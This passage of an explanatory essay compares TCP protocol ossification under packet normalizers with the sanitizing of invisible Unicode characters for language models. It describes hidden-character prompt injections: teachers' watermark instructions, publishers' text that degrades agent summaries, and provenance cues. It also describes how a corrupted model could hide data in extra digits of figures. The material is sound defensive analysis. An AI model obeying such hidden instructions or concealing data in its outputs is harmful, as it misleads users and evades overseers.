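In the same test, the program made 112,308 changes to 100,000 packets of recorded ordinary traffic. Nearly all the changes were in IP headers, and most raised a TTL counter or cleared a flag or priority field. Few users would have noticed, since little of what they did depended on those fields.

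### When a reserved bit comes into use

Handley and colleagues cleared the reserved IP bit instead of dropping the packet, in case engineers someday used the bit. Less careful devices were already causing problems for Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN). Routers had traditionally signaled congestion by dropping packets, but ECN lets them mark packets instead. The recipient reports the mark to the sender, which slows down. A machine asks to use ECN by setting two previously reserved bits in the TCP header.

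*Inappropriate TCP Resets Considered Harmful* (Floyd, 2002) reports a March 2002 test of 12,364 websites. Connection requests using ECN were refused at 203 sites and got no answer at another 420. A visitor using ECN would therefore have failed to reach about 5 percent of the sites, unless their computer tried again without it.

The blocking was probably a reaction to a port scanner called Queso, which set the same two bits. An article in 2000 told administrators that the bits were a sure sign of malicious intentions. The devices that blocked these bits let other reserved bits through, so they were probably not enforcing the standard. Floyd concluded that anyone could effectively attack a new TCP function by using it in a public scanning tool.

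Clearing the bits is gentler than refusing the connection, but it can also do harm. Suppose that machine A asks to use ECN and machine B agrees, but a firewall clears the bits in B's reply:

1. A believes that ECN is off, while B believes that it is on.
2. A congested router marks B's packets instead of dropping them.
3. A does not report the marks, because it isn't using ECN.
4. B never learns of the congestion and may keep sending too fast.

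If the firewall clears the bits in A's first request instead, both machines communicate without ECN and nothing goes wrong. Floyd had suggested clearing reserved bits in a draft. In an email about the draft, Snoeren (2001) warned that this could be dangerous, since a firewall's designers can't know what a future bit will mean. Handley and colleagues' rule for ECN avoids the problem by clearing the bits only on connections that have not negotiated its use, but they could write that rule only because they knew how ECN worked.

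Firewall operators also had a reasonable case. Goldsmith (2001), in the same discussion, pointed out that the TCP standard required that the reserved bits "must be zero", so a device that refused packets with those bits set was following the standard at the time. Reed (2001) quotes Ben Nagy, who thought a firewall should pass ECN only if configured to. There was also at least one real flaw, in which a packet filter meant to admit only packets from established connections would admit others if one of the ECN bits was set.

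Unused options were also a risk in newer protocols such as IPv6, where a sender could hide 2,038 bytes in a packet. In *Is it possible to extend IPv6?*, Custura, Secchi and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of IPv6 options partly to a lack of support in routers and partly to fears of denial-of-service attacks.

Blocking an unused field does almost no harm when an administrator adds the rule, but it causes problems years later, mostly for other people. Floyd noted that such rules are much easier to install than to remove.

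### How hard TCP became to extend

By 2011, engineers wanted to know whether TCP could still change. Its designers had allowed new features to be added through options, which a recipient ignores if it doesn't recognize them. But the last TCP rule on Handley and colleagues' list removes every option that the earlier rules don't cover, and many other devices did something similar.

In *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* (2011), Honda, Nishida and colleagues, including normalizer co-inventor Mark Handley, asked volunteers to run a test program on 142 networks in 24 countries. The program sent specially made packets to the researchers' server, which was on a network free of interfering devices. The server returned a copy of each header as it arrived, and the program compared the copy with the header it had sent.

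One test put an unknown option in the packet that opens a connection. The result depended on the port, a number that indicates what kind of service the connection is for:

| Port | Networks tested | Option removed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (ordinary web pages) | 142 | 20 (14%) |
| 443 (encrypted web pages) | 142 | 9 (6%) |
| 34343 (no assigned use) | 135 | 6 (4%) |

No network dropped the packet because of the option. Across all the tests, at least 25 percent of the routes interfered with TCP in some way beyond basic firewalling. Honda and colleagues concluded that engineers could still extend TCP, but only within tight limits. A sender using a new feature has to request it in the opening packets, keep working if a device removes the request, and never resend data in a different form.

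Normalizers caused only some of the removals. On port 80, proxies, which answer on behalf of the web server, caused 16 of the 20. The sample was small, and many volunteers came from the networking community, so the percentages may not represent the whole Internet.

Even a low rate of interference can prevent a feature from being deployed, depending on what happens when the feature fails. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) compares two extensions to TCP. Multipath TCP, which sends one connection over several routes at once, falls back to ordinary TCP if a device blocks it, so engineers could deploy it wherever it worked. TCP Fast Open, which sends data before the usual opening exchange is complete, depended on nearly every route accepting it. Very few routes failed to accept it, but they were enough to prevent its deployment.

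Thomson and Pauly recommend using extension points regularly, because programs that often receive unfamiliar values come to tolerate them. Some protocols do this artificially with "grease", meaningless values that a program sends from a reserved list. A recipient that can't handle them fails early, while the fault is still easy to fix. This works against careless programming but not against a firewall that blocks unknown values on purpose, a case Thomson and Pauly leave aside.

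### Encryption as a way around the rewriters

Thomson and Pauly's strongest recommendation is encryption, because a device cannot rewrite data it cannot read. Google took this approach with QUIC, an alternative to TCP. *The QUIC Transport Protocol* (Langley, Riddoch and colleagues, 2017) lists rapid deployment and continued evolution among its design goals. According to *QUIC Manageability* (2021), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, QUIC encrypts all the data and most of the control information. It also detects changes made in transit, so a device that alters the protected part of a packet only makes the packet useless.

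QUIC spread quickly. Corbet (2018), in *QUIC as a solution to protocol ossification*, reports a Google developer's estimate that it already carried about 7 percent of Internet traffic. *Demystifying QUIC from the Specifications* (2025) says QUIC became an official standard in 2021 and the basis of HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol.

A normalizer can still raise a QUIC packet's TTL counter or reassemble IP fragments, because QUIC doesn't encrypt the IP header. Encryption does prevent it from comparing resent data or removing an unfamiliar option, and prevents a monitor beside it from searching the contents for a string such as "phf". The IETF's *Considerations around Transport Header Confidentiality, Network Operations, and the Evolution of Internet Transport Protocols* acknowledges that some networks relied on inspecting information that encryption now hides from them.

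Avoiding interference from devices on the network was an explicit goal of the encryption, along with privacy and protection against attacks. The defenders' habit of removing anything unfamiliar therefore helped to bring about a protocol that they could no longer inspect.

### Hidden characters that someone put there on purpose

Text sanitizers also remove things that look useless or suspicious, and invisible characters are the clearest example. These characters have a role in emoji and in scripts such as Persian, and people now also use them to mark text.

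One use of invisible characters is to find out whether a company trained a model on someone's work. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, hide a cue and a reply, both made of invisible characters, between the words of a document. A model trained on the document may produce the reply when a prompt contains the cue.

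To rule out coincidence, the owner of the documents receives K random patterns, publishes only one of them, and later tests the model with all K. If the owner claims a match only when the published pattern ranks among the top k, the chance of a false claim is at most

k / K.

With 100 patterns and a requirement to rank first, the probability of a match by chance is 1 percent. In tests on two open models with 7 billion parameters each, the method detected 96.7 percent of cases with no false alarms. With only 40 marked documents, 4 percent of the training set, the models produced the reply for more than 28 percent of the documents. If each document independently has a 28 percent chance of producing the reply, the chance that none of ten documents does is 0.72^10, or about 4 percent.

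The marks survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training data, but Li and colleagues did not design them to survive deliberate removal. If developers start deleting all invisible characters from training data to prevent prompt injection, authors will lose this evidence. A developer who wanted to destroy the evidence could also claim the deletion was for security.

*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) describes a tool that teachers can use to add an invisible instruction to an assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot, the model is meant to remind the student to do their own work and to end its answer with a fixed code, which the teacher can search for in submitted work. The hidden text survived copying through Word, Google Docs, email and the main course websites, but posting it on X removed it.

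Aiersilan and colleagues tested this with four assignments, three times per model, in July 2026 or earlier. In a smaller follow-up in August they found that some newer products behaved differently. The systems handled the hidden text in several ways:

| What happened | Systems |
|---|---|
| The model added the code every time | Claude 3 to 4, GPT-4 models, Gemini, Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-235B |
| The model added it in fewer than half of the trials | DeepSeek V3, Codestral |
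| The model received the text but never added the code | Qwen2.5-72B |
| The text apparently never reached the model | Recent GPT-5 models, Llama 3 and 4, Mistral Large and Medium |
| The model ignored the instruction and told the user about it | Claude Opus 5 |

These rates are far higher than those in the Reverse CAPTCHA tests, where models without a hint rarely followed invisible instructions. One likely reason is that those instructions asked for a wrong answer, while the teacher's instruction adds a harmless line. The ratings also draw partly on other people's reports, so they are less precise than a count of trials.

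Technically, the teacher's mark is a prompt injection. A sanitizer that removes it protects the student from an instruction the student never saw, but also deprives the teacher of a signal. The characters don't show which matters more. Claude Opus 5's response at least keeps the information, although it also tells the student how the check works. Aiersilan and colleagues recommend that teachers announce the policy in advance and treat a match as a reason for a conversation rather than proof.

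Some other uses of hidden characters are harder to defend. *Out of Sight* (Wang, 2026) describes a way for publishers to hide characters in a page so that AI agents summarize it badly. In tests with real agent software, this reduced accuracy on later tasks by up to 59.7 percent. The aim is to stop companies from reusing articles without permission, but the characters would also spoil the summary for a subscriber who is entitled to read the page. The method assumes that the agent does not clean the text, so a sanitizer would help the subscriber and the unauthorized crawler equally.

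### Marks of origin

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a form that machines can detect. How well such a mark survives a sanitizer depends on where the mark is placed.

Marks made of invisible characters are the easiest to lose. If an organization stores a text's origin in a row of variation selectors, a sanitizer that follows Freytag and colleagues' rule for misplaced characters would remove that record along with any attack.

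The company that runs a model can instead put the mark in the wording. Aiersilan and colleagues describe a common method that splits the vocabulary into two seemingly random halves at every step and makes the model favor one half. A program with access to the split can later check whether the text contains more words from the favored half than expected by chance. Cleaning characters doesn't affect this mark, but paraphrasing every answer to destroy hidden messages would weaken it, because the mark and the messages are both patterns in word choice.

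A digital signature has the opposite weakness. It depends on the exact bytes, so it fails if a sanitizer merely converts a two-part "é" into a single code point. The signer can avoid this by signing the canonical form c(x) instead of the original text x. The signature still matches the cleaned text because applying c again changes nothing. This works only if the signer and the sanitizer use the same rules, which is a reason to prefer standard forms such as NFC to a builder's own list of deletions.

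A sanitizer can also check a mark before removing it and store the result separately from the text. The model then receives clean text, and the system still has a record of where the text came from.

### Whether text will go the way of TCP

Attackers used tag characters to hide instructions, and at least one major chatbot now appears to remove the whole Unicode block that contains them, much as firewalls blocked the bits that Queso had used. The Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property also covers code points reserved for future invisible characters. If the Unicode Consortium later assigns one of these to a character that a script needs, sanitizers that delete everything with this property will damage text in that script until someone updates them.

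Sanitizing text has some advantages over normalizing packets. The same organization usually runs both the sanitizer and the model, so it can correct a bad rule without waiting for thousands of other sites to fix theirs. A rule that removes characters only where they are misplaced also leaves more room for new uses than one that removes them everywhere.

People who want their marks to survive are likely to move them, because they can't encrypt text that the model has to read. Aiersilan and colleagues already suggest combining the invisible characters with a second mark in the wording that would survive light paraphrasing. If many people did this, sanitizers would have to rewrite sentences to remove marks that they can now delete without changing the visible text.

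### Delay, money and damaged facts

Removing characters takes almost no time, but rewriting with a language model takes longer. DataFilter costs $0.0005 and takes up to 0.6 seconds per task. For a million tasks, that comes to $500 and at most 167 hours of waiting, spread over all the users.

Rewriting outputs makes users wait longer. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second and an answer has 500 tokens. Without a rewriter, the user can start reading almost immediately. If the rewriter can't start until the answer is complete, the user waits at least 10 seconds, and the system generates about twice as many tokens.

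The damage to content is a bigger concern. In the experiment with loan summaries, the more thorough paraphraser damaged the facts in 16 percent of the summaries checked. If errors are independent, someone who reads ten such summaries has a chance of

1 − 0.84^10 ≈ 83 percent

of receiving at least one with a damaged fact.

Code, quotations and figures are especially easy to damage because a small change can make them wrong. A paraphrased quotation no longer gives the source's exact words, and a program may stop working if the rewriter renames a variable in one place but not another. Developers who stripped or masked control markers found that models could no longer copy text containing those markers.

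The rewriter can be made to copy these passages exactly, but a corrupted model can then hide data in them. If the model reports a price increase as 4.27183 percent when the reader needs only 4.27, the last three digits can carry about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) of hidden data. The sanitizer can round the figure if it knows how much precision the reader needs, but an engineer checking a calculation may need every digit.

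### How many clean messages each attack costs

Gating reduces these costs, but how much it helps depends on how rare attacks are. Let p be the share of messages that contain an attack and f the share of clean messages that the detector flags by mistake. For each attack present, the gate alters

f × (1 − p) / p

clean messages. If 1 message in 10,000 contains an attack and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, this is 0.01 × 0.9999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 100 clean messages.

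| Share of messages with an attack | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 80,000 | 800 | 80 | 8 |

The last row is a rough guess for web pages, based on the 15,000 planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in a search of 1.2 billion addresses and some other sources. The search may have missed many, and people whom attackers target personally will receive more. The sensitive gate in Dimgba and Williams's experiment altered 35 of 104 clean responses. At a rate of 1 attack in 10,000, it would alter about 3,400 clean responses for each attack.

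If the gate with a 1 percent false-alarm rate stops 90 percent of attacks, it alters about 111 clean messages for each attack it stops, and more than 99 percent of its alarms are false. The gate is worth running only if an average attack does more than about 111 times as much harm as an unnecessary rewrite. This is easily true if the rewrite only deletes a stray invisible character from an English email, but it may not be true if the rewrite paraphrases a contract. If the rewriter damages facts as often as it did in the loan experiment, about 18 contracts will contain a new error for every attack stopped.
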